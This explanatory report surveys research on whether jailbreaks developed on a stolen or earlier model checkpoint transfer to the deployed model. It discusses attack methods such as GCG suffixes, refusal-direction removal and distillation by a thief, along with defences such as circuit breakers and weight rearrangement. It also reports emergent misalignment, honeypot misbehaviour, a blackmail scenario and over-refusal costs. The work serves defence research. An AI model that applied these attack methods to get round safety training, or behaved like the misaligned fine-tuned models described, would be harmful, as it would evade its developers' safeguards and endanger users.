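Distilling the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into the 3-billion one hardly changed their similarity score. Angell et al. think the two were already about as similar as their sizes allowed. A stolen checkpoint may likewise be so similar to the served model that distillation would add little. If months of updates have made them less similar, a thief with a customer account could collect harmless answers from the served model and train the checkpoint on them to make the two more similar again. Refusing harmful requests would not prevent this, because the thief would need only harmless answers.

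### When text attacks fail to carry over

Some text attacks, like attack images, have transferred poorly. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) studied triggers, single strings meant to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models and generally failed on models whose safety training had used preference optimisation (methods such as DPO). These models were very hard to attack even with triggers optimised directly on them. Models with only supervised safety training were much more vulnerable.

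The failed transfers to preference-tuned models are weak evidence of how transfer depends on similarity, because these models also resisted direct attack. The failures still matter to a thief who holds an early, supervised version of a chat model, since a trigger that works on that version may fail after the developer adds preference training.

Nearly all the checkpoints that Tan and colleagues used had gone through RLHF, but GCG still succeeded directly on 24 to 72 per cent of requests. This is probably partly because they made a separate input for each request, which is easier than finding one string that works for all of them. In their RLHF test, unlike the case of the early supervised version, both the starting checkpoint and the variant had already learned to refuse through preference training, and the extra round made only a moderate difference.

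Methods that exploit stability in vision models did poorly on text. Tan and colleagues adapted Ban and Dong's technique to chat models, but its transferred attacks succeeded on only 2 to 11 per cent of requests, less often than ordinary GCG in every model family. When they compared the layers of Llama 2 7B with those of its five variants, they found none that had clearly stayed the same, even among the early layers, which an attacker might expect to be unchanged.

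Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties of an attack that explain why some suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) carry over and others don't. Three were strongly correlated with success:

- how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix
- how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction
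- how far it moves them along other directions, at right angles to refusal

The first two fit the earlier threshold examples, but the third does not, because those examples assumed that movement in other directions had no effect on refusal. In real models, such movement evidently affects refusal, or at least accompanies something that does. A thief could measure all three on the stolen copy, but if fine-tuning has rotated the refusal direction, the measurements will be less accurate for the served model.

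## Training that deliberately changes how refusal is represented

Most of the fine-tuning in those experiments had nothing to do with refusals. A developer who learns that someone has stolen a checkpoint could retrain the model specifically to make the stolen copy less useful for developing attacks against it. Several methods change how a model internally handles harmful requests, although they were designed mainly to protect models whose weights anyone can download.

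The purpose of these training methods affects how researchers test them. Anyone who can download the changed model can develop a new attack directly on it. A thief who has only the old checkpoint must develop attacks on that copy, perhaps adjusting them by querying the served model. A method that fails against attacks developed on the changed model can therefore still protect the developer from this thief.

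### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that harmful answers break down as the model writes them. They trained a LoRA adapter on two collections of text. The first contains harmful answers, with the requests removed for models that already refuse well, because those models might otherwise refuse before reaching the harmful text. The second contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals.

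If h is the original model's activation and h′ is the new model's activation for the same text, the two losses are:

- for harmful text, max(0, cosine similarity of h and h′)
- for other text, ‖h − h′‖

The loss on harmful text reaches zero when h′ is at right angles to h, so later layers no longer receive the vector they would have used to continue the answer. The loss on other text penalises any difference between h′ and h. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

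Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. When they gave the trained Llama 3 8B the start of a harmful answer, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's starting at layer 10. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
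|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Learned input vectors | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Changing refusal-related activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The method also helped against attack images. In a model that reads pictures, it reduced compliance by 84 per cent.

Circuit breakers seem to leave the refusal direction almost unchanged. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) re-estimated the direction after adding circuit breakers and then removed it. Llama 3 8B's refusal score (higher means more refusal) fell from 9.9 to 5.5 with circuit breakers and from 10.0 to 5.7 without them. Gemma 2 9B's score fell to −16.0 in both cases. This is expected, since the training is designed to preserve activations on everything except harmful answers.

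The method therefore adds a second barrier behind refusal. In the table, changing refusal-related activations made the original Llama 3 comply with 91.2 per cent of harmful requests, but the version with circuit breakers complied with only 8.7 per cent. A developer could find that the refusal directions of the stolen copy and the served model match almost perfectly, even though the served model resists attacks that work on the copy.

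### Fresh attacks on circuit breakers

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with learned input vectors. After they changed the optimiser and the search's starting point, the attack's success rate rose from 15.7 to 57.2 per cent for Mistral and from 9.6 to 51.7 per cent for Llama 3. They then sampled 20 responses per request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful. By that looser standard, it succeeded every time on both models.

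The attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers make a model worse. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for a proprietary model, because it requires access to the weights and the ability to insert vectors. It does matter if a thief also steals the updated checkpoint. Schwinn and Geisler add that other evaluators were finding weaknesses to hand-written jailbreaks, which any customer could submit, but they give no success rates for these.

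### Old attacks on circuit breakers

Tan and colleagues tested the case closest to theft. They used their tuned method to make inputs on each starting checkpoint, then tried those inputs on fine-tuned variants with various defences. The table gives average transfer success rates in per cent. "Intent examples" means they added 1,000 examples labelled with the user's intent to the fine-tuning data. The last column shows results for their own defence, a secret rearrangement of the weights before fine-tuning.

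| Starting checkpoint | No defence | Intent examples | Circuit breakers | Secret rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.6 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 23.4 |
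| Baichuan2 7B | 85.6 | 72.4 | 66.2 | 33.8 |

Circuit breakers reduced the average across the eight starting checkpoints from 76 to 59 per cent, only slightly more than the intent examples did. A filter that blocked unnatural text had no effect, because the tuned method produces fairly natural prompts.

These results are hard to reconcile with the near-zero success rates that Zou and colleagues reported. The tuned method is stronger than GCG, which may explain some of the gap, but circuit breakers should interrupt a harmful answer whatever input produced it. Tan's group may have trained them less effectively, or combining them with the other fine-tuning may have weakened them. Measuring how far activations on harmful text had moved would help settle this.

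### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, teaches a model to behave correctly even when something disturbs its activations. If f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer and g is the rest, training looks for weights that minimise

the largest value of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the input, y is the desired output and ε limits the size of the disturbance. At each step, the algorithm first searches for the small vector δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights so that the model produces y anyway. Ordinary adversarial training for language models does the same with the vectors for the input words.

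Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied both methods to Llama 2 7B Chat, with the LAT disturbances at layer 4. LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over more. They measured this using the differences between activations on paired harmful and harmless instructions. The two directions that accounted for the most variance in these differences together made up about 74 per cent of it in the LAT model, compared with 54 per cent in the original.

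They then estimated a refusal direction in each model, removed it, and measured what share of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. The table gives the refusal rates in per cent.

| Model under test | Own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training on word vectors | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
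| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

LAT made the old direction slightly less effective. The model refused 25.8 per cent of requests instead of 20.4, a difference barely larger than chance could produce. LAT did not make the model harder to attack with a new direction, and may have made it slightly easier.

The model adversarially trained on word vectors refused less often after the original model's direction was removed than after its own was, and less often still after the LAT model's was removed. Its own direction was evidently a poor estimate of what controls its refusals. The model seems the most robust only when its own direction is the one removed, so a developer who ran only that test would have overestimated the protection. A thief would have suppressed more refusals with the old direction than with a newly estimated one.

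These tests all change activations inside the model, so they give no direct evidence about text jailbreaks. They show that training can target internal disturbances without moving the refusal direction far.

### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals tend to be short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction. They fine-tuned three small chat models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer answers, plus 5,711 harmless examples. Each longer answer gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and explains why.

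They then estimated new refusal directions in the changed models and removed the most damaging one from the weights, a procedure called abliteration. They considered only directions that left at least 70 per cent of the model's responses coherent. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Ordinary version, before and after removal | Longer refusals, before and after removal |
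|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

This is a strong result against one kind of fresh attack, and it fits the idea that refusal now depends on several directions. In the ordinary version of the smallest model, removing the direction reduced the distance between average harmful and harmless activations by 38 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the retrained version.

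But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal length, because the retrained models were also trained on thousands of additional harmful requests with refusals, while the ordinary versions had no extra training. A third group, trained on the same requests with short refusals, would show how much the longer refusals contributed.

Another possible explanation is timing. If a model starts its answer with a neutral overview, the computation that leads to refusal may happen only after it has begun to write. A direction estimated before the answer starts could then miss that computation, even if a single direction still controlled refusal later in the answer.

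Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't try old directions or text jailbreaks on the changed models, and they warn that other jailbreaks may still work. The training may weaken some old text attacks. GCG, for instance, searches for inputs that make the model begin by agreeing, and a model that has learned to refuse after an introduction may recover from such an opening. Developers would need to test this hypothesis.

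### Hiding the direction without changing behaviour

Truong edited the weights to make the refusal direction harder to find. In the layers that matter for refusal, the edit replaces the usual refusal signal with small random vectors. It then corrects the later layers so that they respond to the random vectors roughly as they did to the original signal. When a freshly estimated direction was removed, the refusal score was 7.8 instead of 5.7 in Llama 3 8B, and −1.3 instead of −16.0 in Gemma 2 9B.

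Truong points out that the edit doesn't stop anyone who has the original weights, because they can remove the direction from the unedited model. The edit would also do little to protect a served model from jailbreaks, since it is supposed to preserve how the model responds to each input.

### A secret rearrangement of the weights

The defence that Tan and colleagues propose also starts with a change that should not affect the model's behaviour. The developer uses a secret key to rearrange the starting checkpoint's weights, then fine-tunes the rearranged version. The attacker has only the original checkpoint.

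The rearrangement shuffles the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward network, reordering the incoming and outgoing weights to match, and rescales the weights in the attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can draw on, and their dot product determines how much information the head takes from that token. The defence multiplies each entry of the query by a factor and divides the matching entry of the key by the same factor, so the dot product stays the same. It similarly rescales the value vectors, which carry the information, and the head's output weights.

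If this works as intended, the model's answers don't change, so old jailbreaks still work immediately afterwards, as with the reordering discussed earlier. Each layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream, so the refusal direction doesn't change either. Only intermediate values within each layer differ, although Tan and colleagues argue that the defence gives the model a different internal representation.

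The transformation comes from a defence against model merging, which combines two models' weights entry by entry. Mismatched entries would ruin the merged model, but a jailbreak doesn't combine weights.

Any protection must therefore arise during the later fine-tuning. But shuffling the hidden units does not change the gradient each one receives, so fine-tuning should produce a shuffled version of the same model, apart from rounding and other random variation.

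Rescaling can change how a model trains. Suppose a query weight and a key weight are both 1, and the model depends on their product. An update of 0.001 to each raises the product by about 0.002. After rescaling by a factor of 10, the weights are 10 and 0.1. Their product is still 1, but the same updates now raise it by about 0.010, five times as much. Adam, a common optimiser, makes updates of roughly the same size whatever the scale of the weights, so rescaling acts like giving each part of the attention heads a different learning rate. The fine-tuned model could end up further from the stolen checkpoint, or in a different place.

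### Whether the rescaling preserves the model

The tested models keep track of word order with rotary position encoding, which groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rescaling therefore leaves the result unchanged only if both entries in a pair are scaled by the same factor.

If a query pair and a key pair are both (1, 1) and their positions differ by a quarter turn, the key rotates to (−1, 1) and the dot product is 0. Doubling the query's first entry and halving the key's gives a query of (2, 1) and a key of (0.5, 1). The key then rotates to (−1, 0.5), so the dot product is −1.5. The dot product would still be 0 if both entries in each pair had the same factor.

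Tan and colleagues describe the defence using the standard attention formula, without the rotation, and don't specify matching factors. They describe separate factors for each head, but in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, several query heads share one key head, so those heads would need the same factors. The released formula may simplify what the researchers did. If it doesn't, the rearrangement altered the models, which may be why old inputs failed.

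Running the tuned inputs on the rearranged checkpoint before any fine-tuning would be a simple way to distinguish these explanations. The inputs succeeded on 87 per cent of requests on the original Llama 2 7B checkpoint and should succeed about as often on the rearranged one. A much lower rate would mean that the rearrangement had changed the model's behaviour. Testing the shuffling and the rescaling separately would also help, since the shuffling alone should give no protection. The published defence results include neither test.

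Tan and colleagues tested an attacker who guesses the key. The attacker rearranged the original checkpoint with a random key, fine-tuned it as a substitute for the target, and used it to prepare the attack. Averaged over the five tasks, the attack succeeded on 18 per cent of requests for Llama 2 7B without guessing and 23 per cent with the best of ten guesses. The rate rose from 31 to 36 per cent for DeepSeek and from 27 to 31 per cent for Qwen 7B.

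This shows that guessing the key at random helps the attacker little, but not that keeping the key secret protects the model. If the rearrangement preserves the model's function, even the correct key gives the attacker no new information about how the starting checkpoint responds to an input. The key could help only by making the substitute's training more like the target's. To measure how much secrecy helps, researchers would have to give the attacker the correct key and see whether the success rate recovers.

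The drop to between 16 and 34 per cent is still large and consistent across all eight starting checkpoints. But the figures come from the group that designed both the attack and the defence, and the proposed explanation doesn't account for them. Developers would need to reproduce the effect on their own models before relying on it.

### What the changes cost

The drop in benchmark scores varies widely, even for the same method. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

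| Method and model | Capability | Another measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Mistral 7B | MT-Bench 7.60 → 7.53 | Over-refusal 2.0% → 3.4% |
| Circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench 8.05 → 8.00 | Over-refusal 2.2% → 6.2% |
| Longer refusals, Llama 2 7B | MMLU 47.5% → 46.4% | Perplexity 14.1 → 16.7 |
| Longer refusals, Qwen2.5 1.5B | MMLU 60.9% → 59.6% | Perplexity 24.1 → 26.7 |
| Truong's edit, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K 70.2% → 68.8% | MMLU 69.1% → 68.8% |
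| Truong's edit, Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K 56.2% → 33.6% | MMLU 74.1% → 69.3% |

Customers would notice some problems that benchmarks may not measure. Circuit breakers barely changed Llama 3's conversation score but nearly tripled its rate of unnecessary refusals. At those rates, a service that handled a million harmless requests would refuse 40,000 more of them. Customers would also notice longer refusals.

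Tan and colleagues found that their rearrangement did little harm to performance on the fine-tuning tasks. After fine-tuning on mathematics, accuracy was 29.3 per cent with the rearrangement and 28.3 per cent without it. After fine-tuning on one of the programming datasets, the share of Python answers with valid syntax was 80.0 per cent with the rearrangement and 83.1 per cent without it.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations. Zou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to stop an answer when it classified the activations as harmful. They set it to cause unnecessary refusals about as often as circuit breakers did. Across five conditions, the classifier reduced Llama 3's average compliance from 32.6 to 9.0 per cent, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1 per cent. They caution that the attacker in this test didn't know about the classifier, but a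 thief with only an old checkpoint might not know about it either.

Any deliberate change to refusal also requires new safety tests, because it can make the model less safe without lowering its benchmark scores. One existing method that Truong tested for comparison raised the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 42 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 2 to 44 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, while both models became better at mathematics.

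## What is known about production models

Most of the controlled experiments used open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers train them for longer and publish few details. Outsiders have to rely on what the developers report and on how the models respond to prompts.

### Features in GPT-4o and its variants

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the company's commercial model GPT-4o. They fine-tuned separate copies, each on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance, and the copies began to give malicious answers on other subjects too. To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to the chat version before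 and after the fine-tuning.

The researchers compared each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 latents with large increases, added each one's vector to the original chat model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. They called the most important of the ten the "toxic persona" latent because, in ordinary text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Subtracting its vector from the fine-tuned copies' activations made them behave better.

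The vector came from the base model's dictionary and still had its effect after all of GPT-4o's chat training. Base models' refusal directions, by contrast, had almost no effect in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. But Wang and colleagues chose these ten latents for their effect on the chat model, so we can infer little from them about how many of the other two million would still work.

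The toxic persona latent also responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Its peak activation is higher on one of these jailbreaks than on a harmless instruction 96 per cent of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93 per cent of the time. This suggests that persona jailbreaks draw on a concept from pretraining, which may be one reason they carry over so well between models. The test doesn't establish that the latent makes these jailbreaks succeed.

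A model's behaviour can look normal while the latent is more active than usual. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the latent was already more active, but the rate of malicious answers was still zero. Wang and colleagues also took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it briefly on good health advice. Malicious answers fell to 0.5 per cent, but the latent did not return to its original level. Nobody has tested whether this remaining activity makes persona jailbreaks easier.

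In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the features that changed in similar experiments related to formatting or individual tokens. Among the rest, jailbreak and role-play features became more active in every model, and refusal features became less active.

Wang and colleagues expected the models' representations to stay similar because these fine-tuning runs were short. They suggest that longer training might require crosscoders.

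### Snapshots of Claude

A snapshot from partway through a developer's own training is closer to what a thief might steal. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic compared a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, with the final model. A sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot worked about as well on others, and its reconstruction error and number of active features remained stable.

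Feature activations barely changed on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on ordinary chat prompts, but mostly in features for the format of a conversation, such as the colon after a speaker's label. The most interesting changes occurred on honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content became more active, while one feature for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs and another for harmful AI personas became less active.

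On one set of honeypots, the feature with the second-largest increase was labeled "AI refusal and cautious response language". For this set, Anthropic measured activations on the prompts alone, so both snapshots processed the same text and differences in their replies can't explain the increase. The same prompts apparently activated refusal more strongly by the end of training. However, an automated system chose the label. The prompts also resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so other harmful requests might not show the same change.

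Anthropic also tested whether the features for artificial content affect behaviour. Without intervention, the final model misbehaved on none of 100 honeypot prompts. Suppressing vectors related to recognising a test, one at a time, raised the rate to at most 8 to 9 per cent, while suppressing ten random features had no such effect. The most common failure was going along with harmful instructions. The final model may therefore avoid misbehaving partly because it recognises the scenario as artificial, a tendency that had grown stronger since the early snapshot. If that also applies to jailbreaks, one that worked on the early snapshot could fail on the final model because it reads like an invented scenario.

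Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.5. On prompts asking the model to help deceive a user, two of the three largest increases were in features for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model processes. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to refuse these requests by treating them as similar to prompt injections. If so, training changed why the model refuses. A wording that hides the harm in a request might have gotten past the early snapshot, but the final model could still refuse because the wording looks like an attempt to override its instructions.

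Refusal features evidently don't grow stronger in every setting as training continues. In a blackmail scenario, a feature for refusing harmful instructions and one for harmful content were among those that decreased most, while features for storytelling increased. Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear, and suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as fiction.

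Opus 4.5's refusal behavior was still changing late in development. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent eight days examining a pre-release snapshot of the model. According to Anthropic, the released version refused harmless requests somewhat less often than that snapshot.

These comparisons are the closest published evidence on how a checkpoint stolen during post-training would differ from the final model. They support the view that most features survive and that many of the changes are in when features activate. But they rank the features that changed most and don't show how much of the model stayed the same. Neither comparison tested whether jailbreaks developed on the early snapshot work on the final model.

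### One model behind several products

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations "sharing identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is open only to vetted users and also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

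Anyone who stole these weights would have the exact model behind all three products. The copy would score perfectly on every measure of similarity, and any jailbreak that worked on it would also work on the original, apart from random variation in the model's answers. The jailbreak could still fail on Fable, because a safeguard might intervene.

Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared a model. When Fable 5's safeguards triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The share would presumably be much higher for someone testing jailbreaks in the areas the safeguards cover, so many of their results could describe Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

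It is much harder to tell whether successive generations share a checkpoint. The system card describes the model behind Fable 5.1 as new, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. It describes pretraining followed by post-training, but doesn't specify whether Anthropic started from random weights or from an earlier model. The more recent cutoff is compatible with either starting point.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because OpenAI changed the mix of pretraining data. This suggests that OpenAI repeated at least some of the pretraining, which would make Astra less likely to be a direct descendant of Sol's finished chat model. But a developer can also continue pretraining an existing base model on new data, so the two could still share an ancestor.

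### The same jailbreaks over time

Several groups have tested old jailbreaks on new versions of closed models. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested prompts shared online on three versions of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023. Prompts from the largest online communities worked about equally well on the first two versions but less well on the third. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

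The November version also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they were placed inside the failed prompts. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks. But OpenAI could have produced the same effect by training the model to refuse anything phrased like a well-known jailbreak. Harmful questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded about as often as before, which fits both explanations.

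*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its tests every two weeks. Success against GPT-3.5 declined for every attack except PAIR, though two of the others declined only slightly. Results for GPT-4 changed less. PAIR normally uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt in response to the target's answers, so its continued success may mean that new jailbreaks were still easy to find, even if the old ones had stopped working.

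Newer versions of a model are not always more resistant to attacks. In *Robustness Over Time* (2023), the January 2024 version of GPT-4 was the most resistant to all three attacks, but the April version was the least resistant to one of them. The most resistant version of GPT-4o was the latest one tested.

More recent evidence is informal. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated method for finding jailbreaks, mentions that attacks developed for Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. The researchers did not measure how often the attacks carried over, and "minimal adaptation" means they changed at least some of the inputs.

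### Why these tests can't isolate the weights

A customer sees only the output of a whole system. A filter may check the prompt, the developer may add hidden instructions (the system prompt), the model writes an answer, and another filter may check the answer. If an old jailbreak stops working, any of these parts could be the reason.

Suppose a set of jailbreaks succeeded 60 per cent of the time on an old version with no filter, and succeeds 30 per cent of the time on the new one. At least three different histories would produce this result:

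| What the developer changed | Attacks the filter blocks | Success of the remaining attacks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Filter only | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Both | 60% | 75% | 30% |

In the last row, the new model is easier to jailbreak than the old one, but the filter more than compensates for it. Someone who saw only the overall rate might conclude that training had made the model safer.

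Hidden instructions can also change how a production model behaves. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A researcher who uses the model without that prompt might therefore get different results than a customer on the website would, even though the weights are the same.

OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the response to a prompt can depend on who sends it. If a researcher's early tests led OpenAI to flag the account, later tests could fail for that reason alone.

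The developer can separate these causes by running the same prompts on the old and new weights, with identical instructions and no filters, and sampling several answers to each prompt. OpenAI already checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Outsiders can't learn how much of the protection comes from the weights unless OpenAI publishes separate results for the model and the filters.

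### How production differs from the laboratory

The length of reinforcement learning is probably the most important difference. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, even a short extra round of RLHF made transferred attacks less successful. Months of training that includes refusals should reduce their success further, because each round gives the developer another chance to change how the model responds to harmful requests. This reasoning is fairly good, but no published experiment has tracked transfer over such a long training run.

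The case is weaker for reinforcement learning on other subjects. It tends to leave representations almost unchanged, and the stability of Anthropic's dictionary suggests that general features in a commercial model also stay almost the same. However, when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad advice on one subject, it became malicious on others, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned characters from known jailbreaks. This training was deliberately harmful, but it shows that a reward on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. If ordinary training accidentally weakened refusals, old attacks would work more often.

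Attacks might transfer better or worse as models get larger. The relative gap between base and instruct weights is smaller in larger models, which might help attacks carry over, but Tan and colleagues' attacks did somewhat worse on their 70-billion-parameter variants. Neither result is a strong basis for predicting transfer in a model many times larger. Anthropic's crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet suggested that features carry over at commercial scale, but this doesn't show that refusals stay vulnerable to the same inputs. The transfer rates from small models are still the best starting guess, with a wide margin of error.

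Undisclosed training should lower transfer most clearly for jailbreaks that the developer has already seen. A company that tests each new model against its collection of old attacks can keep training until they fail. If a thief develops jailbreaks privately on a stolen copy, the developer won't have them to test. They would fail only if the training also worked against unseen jailbreaks or happened to disrupt them. Repeating the pretraining would probably lower transfer too, especially for attack strings fitted to one set of weights.

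Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 partly on text generated by other models, but does not name those models in the system card. If an earlier Claude model wrote some of that text, training on it may have made Fable 5.1 more similar to that model, even if Fable 5.1 did not inherit its weights. Distillation had this effect in Angell et al.'s experiments.
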